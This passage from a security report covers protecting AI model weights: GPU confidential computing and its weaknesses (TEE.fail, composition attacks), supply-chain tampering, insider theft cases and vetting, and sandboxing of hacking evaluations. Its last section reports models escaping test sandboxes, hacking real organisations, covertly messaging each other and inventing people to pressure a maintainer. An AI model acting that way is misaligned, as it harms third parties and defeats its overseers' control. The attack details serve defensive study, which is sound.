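2. When the GPU starts, it runs only firmware (its built-in software) that carries NVIDIA's digital signature. Each program checks the next, starting from code that is permanently in the chip. This process, called secure boot, stops an attacker from installing firmware that turns the other protections off.
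3. The server's main processor creates a confidential virtual machine, a closed software environment whose memory the processor encrypts. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs need an Intel or AMD processor that can do this. The virtual machine and the GPU then agree on keys and encrypt the data that passes between them. An administrator can no longer read the processor's memory, and a device that taps the connection to the GPU records only encrypted data.
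4. The GPU issues a signed report containing 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. Software in the virtual machine compares them with approved values from NVIDIA and checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the chip's certificates. This is attestation, a cryptographic proof of what a chip is and what software it is running. It catches machines with altered firmware or the wrong settings.
5. The weights have stayed encrypted until now. A separate service called a key broker checks the attestation and then sends the decryption key into the protected memory, as NVIDIA describes. Someone who has copied the encrypted file to another machine can't get the key.
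6. The GPU decrypts the weights into a closed region of its own memory, and its hardware blocks the rest of the server from reading that region. To test the barrier, Gu and colleagues scanned about 4 million addresses through which a server normally controls a GPU. With the protection on, 99.78 percent returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values, and there is no public documentation of what they all do.
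7. The GPU encrypts its results before they leave the closed region. Each message also depends on a counter, so an attacker can't record a valid message and send it again later. When the session ends, the GPU deletes its keys and wipes the memory, which leaves nothing for the machine's next user to find.

If the developer runs the key broker itself, the cloud company never holds the key. However, attestation identifies the software without showing that it is safe. A machine running a program that prints out the weights will pass every check if someone at the developer has approved that program.

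The closed memory also makes work harder for the developer's security team. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists as one barrier to practical use the uncertainty about how to respond to an incident without looking inside the protected area. It also reports that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working to bring confidential computing to the machines that answer customers' requests. Training has received less attention, though it involves equally sensitive material.

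### What the chip still depends on

Gu and colleagues found some leaks on the H100. The GPU and the processor encrypted the content of their commands but left most of the accompanying data readable, so an attacker who controlled the server could follow the commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The duration of large transfers also revealed their size. These leaks expose the GPU's activity but not the weights. However, they could not assess the data path used by CUDA, NVIDIA's main programming software, because much of its code is closed. A developer that uses the system therefore has to trust NVIDIA a good deal.

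It also depends on the main processor's security. In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues object that Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks rely on the protected processor rather than on the GPU's own controls. The virtual machine has full authority to configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into it has effectively defeated the GPU's protection too. Researchers have found a number of flaws in both Intel's and AMD's versions of this processor protection. The draft calls for a GPU that cuts off the server's access before decrypting anything and restores access only after encrypting the results, regardless of any instructions from the server's software.

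In a subtler attack, which the draft calls a composition attack, an attacker combines approved operations to get data out. Much of a language model's computation consists of multiplying a list of numbers by a table of weights. Suppose an attacker controls the server and can request this operation with any input and read the raw result. An input with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else returns one row of the table exactly, so 10,000 such requests, all using properly signed code, would copy a table with 10,000 rows. In normal use, the raw result stays inside the chip and goes straight into the next calculation, so keeping the weights secret depends on the order in which operations run as well as on the operations themselves.

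Thiergart and colleagues see two promising answers. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, doesn't require the main processor to be trusted. The AI chip controls access to its own memory, and its firmware checks that operations run in an approved sequence. A developer can't add these features to a chip it has bought, so it needs the manufacturer's help.

The alternative is to combine many small operations into one larger program, called a fused kernel, and verify that it can't leak data either alone or together with the other approved programs. The server then can't request the intermediate results. A developer could do this without the chip maker, but the software would be harder to write. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either approach is feasible for training, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals. Fused kernels look best suited to running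 a finished model, where the same calculation repeats billions of times. Researchers who study a model's internals usually want to see the intermediate results that fusing hides.

### Cheap attacks on memory

The draft also says that chip makers' commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix demonstrated such an attack in *TEE.fail*. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The encryption always turns the same data at the same memory location into the same scrambled result, so patterns remain visible. The researchers used these patterns to recover the processor's secret attestation keys, with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

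Two attacks published shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, also used a device on the memory connection, but they worked only against DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) links both to its third-generation Xeon server processors. The TEE.fail attack works against the newer DDR5, and the notice lists Intel's fourth-generation, fifth-generation and Xeon 6 processors as affected. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also affects AMD's latest protection for virtual machines.

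The attack also affects NVIDIA's GPUs because their attestation relies on the processor. With the recovered keys, the researchers ran GPU work outside the protected environment and still passed NVIDIA's attestation. The same method could get a developer's key broker to send the decryption key to a machine whose operator can read everything. The attack doesn't tap the GPU's own memory, which is inside the same package as the chip and much harder to reach, but a thief who has the decryption key can decrypt the weights without doing so.

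None of the processor makers has offered a fix. Intel said the work did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations. NVIDIA's position is less clear. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper published two months before TEE.fail, excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks. It lists protection against basic ones as a goal and specifically mentions devices that tap DDR memory. The SL5 draft is therefore a little too sweeping about NVIDIA. But the white paper leaves protection of the processor's memory to the processor makers, who don't promise to stop this attack, so no company has agreed to protect NVIDIA's customers from it.

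An attack that costs less than $1,000 is within the budget of OC1, the weakest of RAND's five classes of attacker. The need for physical access to the machine keeps amateurs out, so confidential computing protects weights much better in a guarded building than in one run by someone the developer doesn't trust. A developer can also set its key broker to accept only machines it has recorded and locked away. Keys taken from a second-hand server would then be useless, and the attacker would have to reach one of the guarded machines.

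### What the newest chips offer

Early confidential computing covered too few GPUs for frontier models. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model needs at least 25 H100s, which constantly exchange data. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Hopper's protected mode for multiple GPUs covered at most eight and left the traffic between them unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts that traffic, but still for at most eight GPUs in one virtual machine. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of Blackwell's performance, notes that on one eight-GPU server the operator still runs the software that manages the links between the chips.

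The Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, goes much further by encrypting every connection across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. NVIDIA says it is now in full production. A trillion-weight model should fit comfortably inside one protected rack, so the system is far more useful for serving customers. A large training run would still span many racks, and the developer would have to protect the traffic between them separately.

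NVIDIA claims that a protected system runs at up to 98 percent of the speed of an unprotected one, depending on the workload. On Hopper, the slowdown was small for workloads that mostly compute and larger for those that move a lot of data between the CPU and the GPU. If the slowdown is only a few percent, speed is no longer a good reason for a developer to leave the protection off when running a model.

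NVIDIA has also begun to sell the feature directly to frontier developers. Its Confidential Bare Metal option lets a developer control a dedicated server in another company's data centre and treats that company as untrusted. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, dates the launch to 21 October 2026. Physical attacks matter most in the setting this product is designed for, because the other company's staff still have physical access to the server.

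Rubin only partly closes the gaps in the SL5 draft. The processors in the rack are NVIDIA's own, so a developer relies on one fewer company but still has to trust the processors. In its description of Rubin, NVIDIA doesn't specifically claim that the system resists someone who opens the rack, and it doesn't mention any control over the order in which approved operations run.

### Hardware that never gives up the weights

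*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests providing the tamper protection that the SL5 draft requires with memory that wipes itself when someone interferes with it, and with sealed enclosures around single chips, servers or whole racks. Makers of secure hardware already use enclosures like these, but AI chips produce far more heat than the equipment usually kept in them. Each coolant pipe through the enclosure wall is another opening to protect. False alarms would also be expensive, because a rack that wiped itself whenever a technician bumped it could interrupt a training run.

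Gekker and colleagues go further and propose a secure weight module, a more detailed version of the tamperproof box that RAND suggested in 2024. The module would do all the model's computing itself, with no operating system or drivers for an attacker to take over. One part of its memory would hold the weights and accept them only once, and another would hold inputs and outputs. The fixed circuits connecting the two would be unable to carry weights to the output side. An independent monitor would raise a fault if the chip did anything outside its short list of valid operations.

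It might also be possible to formally verify a device this simple. Formal verification is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU, which has billions of transistors and a complicated design. The sealed devices that protect encryption keys contain fairly simple circuits, but a secure weight module must contain something close to a full GPU. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a performance loss of less than 10 percent.

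They estimate that the complete module is several years from production. They cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against leading states would alone take between 18 months and four years. Updates are also difficult because new firmware changes the measurements that attestation checks, and a careless update process could lock out genuine modules or let altered ones in. The model's answers also reveal something about it, however well the module is sealed. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations a key-protecting device can safely offer, and nobody has done the equivalent work for AI models.

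*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two other ways to tie weights to hardware. One uses the tiny physical differences between chips as a fingerprint, so that the model works properly only on the chip it was prepared for. A thief would need that chip as well as the file. The other, more radical, is to build the weights permanently into the silicon. There would be no file to copy, but the developer would need new chips for every new version of the model. This might suit a small model that rarely changes, but it doesn't suit a frontier developer that updates its models every few months.

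### Tampering before delivery

All of these protections depend on the chip matching its maker's design. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other security mechanism. Attestation wouldn't necessarily reveal the backdoor, because it measures software and settings rather than circuits, and the altered chip could still have a genuine factory key and run genuine firmware.

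Tampering can also happen elsewhere in the server. Most servers have a small management computer that gives technicians remote access to almost everything in the machine. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks the management computer's routes to customers' data, but that computer is one of many parts that come from other suppliers. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a demonstration by NVIDIA and Eclypsium, which sells hardware and firmware protection. The demonstration showed that compromised infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. Attackers could therefore use the supply chain to sabotage models as well as steal them.

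The SL5 draft requires developers to inspect critical hardware before use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Developers must also test a sample of AI chips to confirm that the security features work. Sampling can reveal widespread faults but is likely to miss a few altered chips. Suppose a developer buys 100,000 chips and thoroughly inspects 300. If 1 percent of the chips are altered, the developer has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If a state has altered only ten, the chance is about 3 percent.

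To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of those ten, the developer would need to inspect about 26,000 chips. At an hour per chip, a single inspection station running around the clock would take three years, and the chips would be out of date by then. This estimate assumes that an inspector always recognises an altered chip. If the attacker changed the design before production, every chip would contain the same hidden circuit, and comparing the chips with each other would not reveal it.

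The draft therefore puts much of the effort into choosing and checking suppliers. Developers would keep an inventory of suppliers and write security requirements into their contracts, covering subcontractors too. They would also buy from several suppliers where possible, which is difficult because so few companies make frontier AI chips. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme gives access to vetted manufacturers, but private companies can use it only for government contracts. Limits on outbound data are a useful backstop, because even if a hidden circuit can read the weights, an attacker still has to get them out of the building.

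Developers can't fix most of these weaknesses after buying the chips. Security features have to be in the design before tapeout, when the design goes to the factory, and Thiergart and colleagues say such features take years to develop. Some also require several companies to coordinate. For example, NVIDIA's faster way of encrypting traffic between processor and GPU works only if both chips and any switch between them support it. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable chips will exist in time for SL5 in 2028 or 2029.

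NVIDIA released confidential computing for early access in July 2023, on a single generation of GPU, and took about three years to extend it to a full rack. Banks, hospitals and cloud companies had commercial reasons to want it. Far fewer customers need a chip that can withstand a foreign intelligence service with a laboratory, so chip makers have less reason to build one quickly.

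## What can be done about insiders?

Outbound limits, sealed chips and guarded buildings all need exceptions for the people who approve the code that runs next to the weights, replace broken chips and raise the outbound limit when traffic grows. Insiders differ a lot in what they want and what they can reach, so a control that stops one may not stop another.

- A thief for gain wants money or a head start in a new business, and usually works alone.
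- A recruited or coerced employee works for someone who has paid them, appealed to their loyalties or threatened their family. They may have been honest when they joined, in which case checks at hiring find nothing.
- An applicant under a false identity is dishonest from the start, but a background check can come back clean because it examines somebody else's life.
- A contractor or data-centre technician may have no login at the developer but can touch the machines. Another company hired and vetted them.
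- An executive can change the rules, or tell other people to ignore them.

### Nineteen months at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. Google logged file transfers and had software to monitor them, but Ding copied text from the files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded the PDFs. Soon after the uploads began, a Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company in China.

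Google noticed only when Ding uploaded more files in December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched his earlier activity and found the 500 files, 19 months after the first upload. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when Ding was in China.

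Ding took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that links thousands of chips into one machine. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* adds that he downloaded the secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He must therefore have downloaded them after signing the statement.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Each remaining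 count carried up to ten years, but on 1 September Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing his conviction. In October the US imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

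Ding was an unsophisticated thief and still went unnoticed at Google for 19 months, so a trained one could presumably do better. Weights would have been harder to take this way, because Ding's files would probably fit in a gigabyte and a trillion-weight model is about 2,000 times that size. Google had logged what he did, but it found the earlier uploads only when it searched his network history after learning about his start-up.

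### A recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder in a conference room used by its executives. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company used its own models to trace the device to an employee who had planted it a few days earlier. The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who was not authorised to enter the room, near it about six times in September. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

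OpenAI said it had no indication that the arrested engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. It called the recorder "sophisticated", but Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device* describes a cheap microcontroller.

Prosecutors and his lawyer disagree about whether anyone sent him. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family was recruiting him for an AI project at home, and cite frequent WhatsApp messages in 2025 and 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). His lawyer says that prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked for Saudi Arabia. The judge first kept him in jail, then allowed his release on a $1 million bond in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge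 Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). By 3 December prosecutors were asking the court to revoke the bond, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). He has not yet stood trial.

Ding had a foreign job offer, and prosecutors say Alfozan was discussing one. Both look much like ordinary job hunting in an industry where companies constantly poach each other's staff.

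A Financial Times investigation in November put the OpenAI case in a wider pattern. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises the investigation and names two other cases that drew Silicon Valley's attention to state spying: an affair involving Nvidia, and a Russian charged with stalking staff at Palantir, a data analysis company. She also quotes Anthropic's securities filing from before its stock market listing, in which the company said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join.

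Outside AI, the best-known false applicants are North Koreans who take remote technology jobs under stolen American identities, mostly to earn money for their government. Meeting new staff in person and checking their documents should stop most of them. These checks don't stop an agent who applies under their own name with a real degree, which is the kind RAND expects from the strongest states.

### Making one person insufficient

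The simplest control is to give fewer people access, and the next simplest is to require two people for any dangerous operation. Thiergart and colleagues require two-person approval for critical operations on protected models, and let developers enforce it with an approval workflow or split keys.

In an approval workflow, software holds one person's request until a second person approves it. Whoever administers that software may be able to approve the request alone. Split keys avoid this problem because no single person has the whole key.

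Suppose the key that decrypts the weights is the number 7. The security team picks a random number, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The first custodian gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 10. The second gets the height at x = 2, which is 13, and the third gets the height at x = 3, which is 16. Any two of them can work out the line and find the key, which is the line's height at x = 0. One custodian alone knows a single point, and lines through that point could give any key. Real systems do the same with enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. To require three custodians, the team uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

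The pieces of the key still have to be combined on some machine, and anyone who controls that machine gets the whole key. The pieces should therefore be combined only inside protected hardware that uses the key without revealing it.

How much this helps depends on how many people have access. Suppose each of them has a 1 percent chance of being willing to steal, regardless of what the others would do. The table gives the chance that the group contains enough willing thieves.

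| People with access | One thief is enough | Two needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% | 8% |

A two-person rule cuts the risk by a factor of about ten when 20 people have access, but by a factor of less than three when 100 do. RAND's suggested limits for SL3 are 20 people who may copy the weights and 100 who may use the capped machines.

Two people with the highest staff clearance must always be present in a Red Zone. Escorts, who log everything a visitor does, are the main protection against outside technicians, but only if they understand the technicians' work. A guard who has never seen a memory chip replaced could watch someone attach a recording device to a server and think it was a repair.

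### When two people cooperate

The numbers in the table are based on the assumption that each thief decides to steal independently, which is reasonable when the motive is greed. A would-be thief also has to find a partner, and asking the wrong colleague would end the plan. A state can get around both difficulties by recruiting two people who don't know about each other and having a handler tell each of them when to act.

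Rotating the second approver makes collusion harder, and the NIST guidance in the SL5 draft recommends it. If 20 people have access and the system picks the second approver at random, a thief with one accomplice has a 1 in 19 chance of getting that accomplice. Otherwise, an honest colleague sees a strange request. A small team that covers nights and holidays may have fewer people available, which would raise the thief's chance.

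The second person may also help without meaning any harm. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge had agreed to do so from time to time while Ding travelled, and the indictment does not allege that they knew about the theft. People do favours for colleagues, and someone who approves 50 routine requests a day will probably approve a harmful one too. Reviewers need few enough requests to read each one, and occasional fake requests would show whether they do.

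Coercion is a different problem because the person under threat may have an excellent record. A two-person rule gives such people some protection. If an engineer can't get the weights alone, an attacker gains nothing by threatening the engineer's parents without also having leverage over a second person.

The draft also asks many staff to report foreign contacts, so the company may hear about pressure on them early. But an employee who expects to lose their job for reporting a threat has a strong reason to keep quiet, so the company needs to promise to help people who come forward and not punish them. The reporting rule is also nearly useless against employees who lie. Google's employment agreement already barred outside work that competed with its business, and Ding never told Google about either company.

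Executives are the hardest insiders to control with approvals, since both approvers may say yes because their boss asked. Split keys don't help much if everyone who holds a piece reports to the same person. The holders should be in different parts of the company, and at least one should be able to refuse without risking their career. Constantin reports that at Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. However, a chief executive can usually replace the key holders, so only the board or someone outside the company can restrain one who is determined to get around the rules.

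### Five tiers of staff

Thiergart and colleagues propose giving every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on how close it comes to protected models and critical systems. The lowest level covers ordinary company access, and the highest covers the custodians of the weights.

| Tier | Vetting | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form and basic checks | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
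| 3 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | Also reports foreign contacts, accepts limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also interviews with the person and their references | Also gives notice of travel, accepts two-person approval |
| 5 | As tier 4, with the most thorough checks | Also follows custodian rules, accepts restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is modeled on the SF-86, the long questionnaire for US security clearance applicants, but the company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the bottom tier and every 13 months at the top. The gap between the tiers is surprisingly small, and a custodian recruited soon after one screening could go a year before the next.

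Monitoring has to cover the time between screenings. At the lower tiers, it means occasional criminal record checks and account audits. At the top tier, the company closely watches everything people do on the most sensitive systems. Security, legal and personnel staff share what they know, because some insiders show warning signs, such as long-running resentment or conflicts with colleagues, before they do anything suspicious on a computer. If the signs are serious enough, the company suspends the person's access while it investigates.

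In Ding's case, suspending him on 8 December 2023 wouldn't have recovered the files in his personal account. But a team that treated his new uploads as a warning might have searched his old ones that day, while he was still an employee and before he copied the secrets to his own computer.

### What a company cannot find out

The draft describes its tiers as the strongest feasible private substitute for a government clearance, but expresses doubt that they are strong enough. RAND's guide to government vetting lists foreign contacts, finances, police records, drug use, mental health and personal associations among the subjects that concern applicants. A company can ask about some of these, but the government can also check the answers against intelligence files, immigration records and reports from allied services. For example, only the government would know if a foreign spy agency had discussed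 an applicant on a line that the NSA taps.

The US government also has stronger tools than private employers for getting honest answers. Lying on the SF-86 is a federal crime, while someone who lies to an employer usually risks only losing the job. The *Trusted Workforce Policy Index* includes a directive on polygraph (lie-detector) tests for people with access to classified information. A 1988 law bars most private employers from using polygraphs. The ban may matter little, since Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow.

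Other laws limit the checks themselves. US employers need a person's permission before they buy a background report, and must show that person the report before rejecting them because of it. California, where most of the leading developers are based, generally forbids employers to demand access to personal social media accounts. It also refuses to enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so the top tier's restrictions on former staff may amount to little more than a duty of secrecy.

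The SL5 Task Force calls vetting at the highest tiers an active area of research and is developing two ways to do it. In one, the government investigates and clears the staff, which would give the most assurance but might need new legal authority. In the other, companies vet staff themselves using the five tiers, ideally with some information from the government.

A government clearance is no guarantee against insiders either, since Ames and Snowden both had one. But requiring one would make it considerably riskier for a state's agent to apply for a job, which is the route for a state that RAND finds most worrying.

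### The cost of suspicion

Even good checks mostly flag innocent people, because spies are rare. Suppose a company of 4,000 employs four foreign agents, and its checks flag three of them plus 2 percent of everyone else. That makes about 83 suspects, 80 of them innocent. If the company dismisses them all, it loses good staff and may face lawsuits, and if it investigates them all, the news will spread.

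The burden would fall mainly on immigrants. A large share of the researchers at US developers were born abroad, many of them in China and India. Most have relatives and old classmates in their home countries, so a rule about foreign contacts that affects a few people in an ordinary company would affect much of a research team. US clearances normally require citizenship, so requiring clearances could exclude many of these researchers altogether. A company can't simply hire Americans instead, because US law bars discrimination by national origin and usually stops an employer from insisting on citizenship unless a law or government contract requires it.

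The Wire China reports that prosecutors at Ding's trial took care to deny that his nationality was the reason for the case. A developer has a practical reason to be as careful about nationality, because employees who think the company suspects them are less likely to report an odd approach from a stranger and more likely to leave for a competitor with everything they know.

Monitoring can also discourage whistleblowers. Software that detects people quietly collecting internal documents will flag both spies and employees gathering evidence of a safety problem for a regulator. Developers could reduce this effect by concentrating the strictest monitoring on the few people who can reach the weights. In a company of 4,000, for example, if 20 people accept intensive checks as a condition of a specific job, the rest can work under fairly normal rules.

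AI companies are already taking some steps against insider threats. Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, and that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces".

### Who is a "sophisticated insider"?

A developer can make a promise about insiders much easier to keep by narrowing which insiders it covers. Under its policy in 2025, Anthropic promised strong protection against most attackers at its third safety level, but excluded "sophisticated insiders". It defined them as insiders who had lasting access to systems that process model weights, or could ask for temporary access.

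Anthropic runs its models partly on machines owned by Amazon and Google. One critic pointed out that managers and executives at such companies can access those machines, which seemed to make them sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's exception for sophisticated insiders would then cover many people who don't work for Anthropic, some of them at direct competitors. If they weren't sophisticated insiders, Anthropic had promised to stop them, and the critic doubted that it could, which would mean the company was breaking its own policy.

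An Anthropic employee replied that they had understood the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and that the partners had fewer such people than Anthropic did. On that reading, the company had promised to stop a technician who could touch a server but had no permission to read the weights. The employee believed the company was well protected against such people, but said they didn't know every detail of how it had checked its partners' security. They admitted that, even after asking around, they didn't know why the policy used the broader wording. They stressed that leaving a group out of the standard didn't mean the company would disregard a theft by someone in that group.

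Another defender of the company argued that standing next to a server is very different from being able to read its data. Amazon has designed its cloud servers so that no employee, however senior, can look at customers' data, and an outside security firm found no gaps in the design. The critic replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of breaking into it. The critic thought a moderately skilled team with a typical rack could read the weights while the model was running.

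The employee's reading is better for the public because it leaves fewer people outside the promise, but the critic's reading fits the policy's wording more naturally. On the technical question, Amazon's design protects well against an administrator who tries to log in, but less well against someone who opens the machine with a senior manager's permission. TEE.fail describes attacks on Intel's and AMD's protections, not Amazon's, but those attacks required less than $1,000 of equipment once the attackers had physical access to the server. A thief in a working data centre would also have to install the equipment without alerting a guard or setting off an alarm, and a senior manager could help with that.

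Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Any developer that rents its machines could avoid the same argument by listing the groups its promise covers, such as cloud technicians and their managers, and saying how many people are in each.

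## What does it take to test a dangerous model in isolation?

A developer needs to know what a model can do before choosing its security level, but some of the tests that show this are dangerous. Tests of hacking ability need isolation most, because they give the model a computer, tools and a network to attack, while questions about pathogens produce text that people can read before anything happens. Hacking tests are often capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag".

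Testers also switch off the filters that block hacking in released models, because otherwise they would be measuring the filters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that these tests select for persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. Models already look for shortcuts in safer settings, and *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. Cheating in a hacking test can mean breaking into a real company, which is more serious than a spoiled score in mathematics. A hacking test also rewards the skill a model would need to escape its sandbox, because the sandbox is itself made of software.

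### Four grades of isolation

Testers have no agreed scale for isolation, but the main arrangements fall roughly into four grades.

| Grade | Connections to the outside | Where the weights are | Main ways it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sandbox | A link to the model, sometimes a few other services | With the developer | Wrong settings, or a flaw in the sandbox or in a service it can reach |
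| Separate network | One controlled link to the model, or none | With the developer or on the test network | A flaw in the link, or a forgotten connection |
| Air gap | None | At the test site | Portable drives, staff, stray signals |
| Classified government site | None to any public network | At the site | The same, but with guards, vetting and inspections in the way |

When a tester uses an ordinary sandbox, the weights can stay with the developer. An air gap removes every outside connection, so the tester needs a copy of the weights on site, which gives thieves another target. The tester could instead bring the challenges to the developer's own isolated network, but the test would be somewhat less independent.

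### What went wrong in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had caused the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents, each involving a different model, across six runs. All three incidents happened in test environments run by the AI security company Irregular. The prompts described the environment to Claude as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines online.

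The models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, they obtained login credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a malicious software package was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

The search had missed a fourth incident, from January, in an environment built by the same partner. Anthropic found it in August, along with other runs that had internet access, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic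 found no other cases as severe.

The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, so spot checks are a poor safeguard. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. A random 1 percent sample would have about a 6 percent chance of including any of the six runs.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September it had revised that view, after concluding that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. In Anthropic's simulation of one type of failure, Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded the malicious package, took a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so roughly 30 percent of the time, which is still too often for a tester to rely on them to stay inside an open sandbox.

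In AISI's case, by contrast, staff had provided internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that they wanted to match what a capable human attacker could do and to let the agents download tools. They ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

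Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such actions in nine of the model's 43 runs, about one in five. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

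OpenAI's case is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a software sandbox, because its engineers had tested the sandbox and closed it to the internet. OpenAI (2026) says the sandbox could connect only to an internal service for installing software packages. That service could reach the internet, and the models found a zero-day in it. Every sandbox's isolation therefore depended on a shared service that wasn't isolated. Agents that were supposed to work separately also used the service to leave each other messages.

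People missed warnings too. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and getting forbidden internet access as early as late May. When the package service went down in July, the leaders handling the outage didn't know how significant the team's observations were, so staff repaired the service and the tests resumed. OpenAI used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

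Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions another OpenAI case, disclosed a day earlier, in which the company paused an unreleased model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. METR (2026), however, found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its own tests.

### What the testers changed

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) says most testing could resume after the institute had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed its test designs. Staff must now justify giving a model internet access.

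OpenAI lost more time to its changes because it had to rebuild systems it also used for training. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models meant for release, and a hold on the company's largest planned training run. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are now expected to pause the work.

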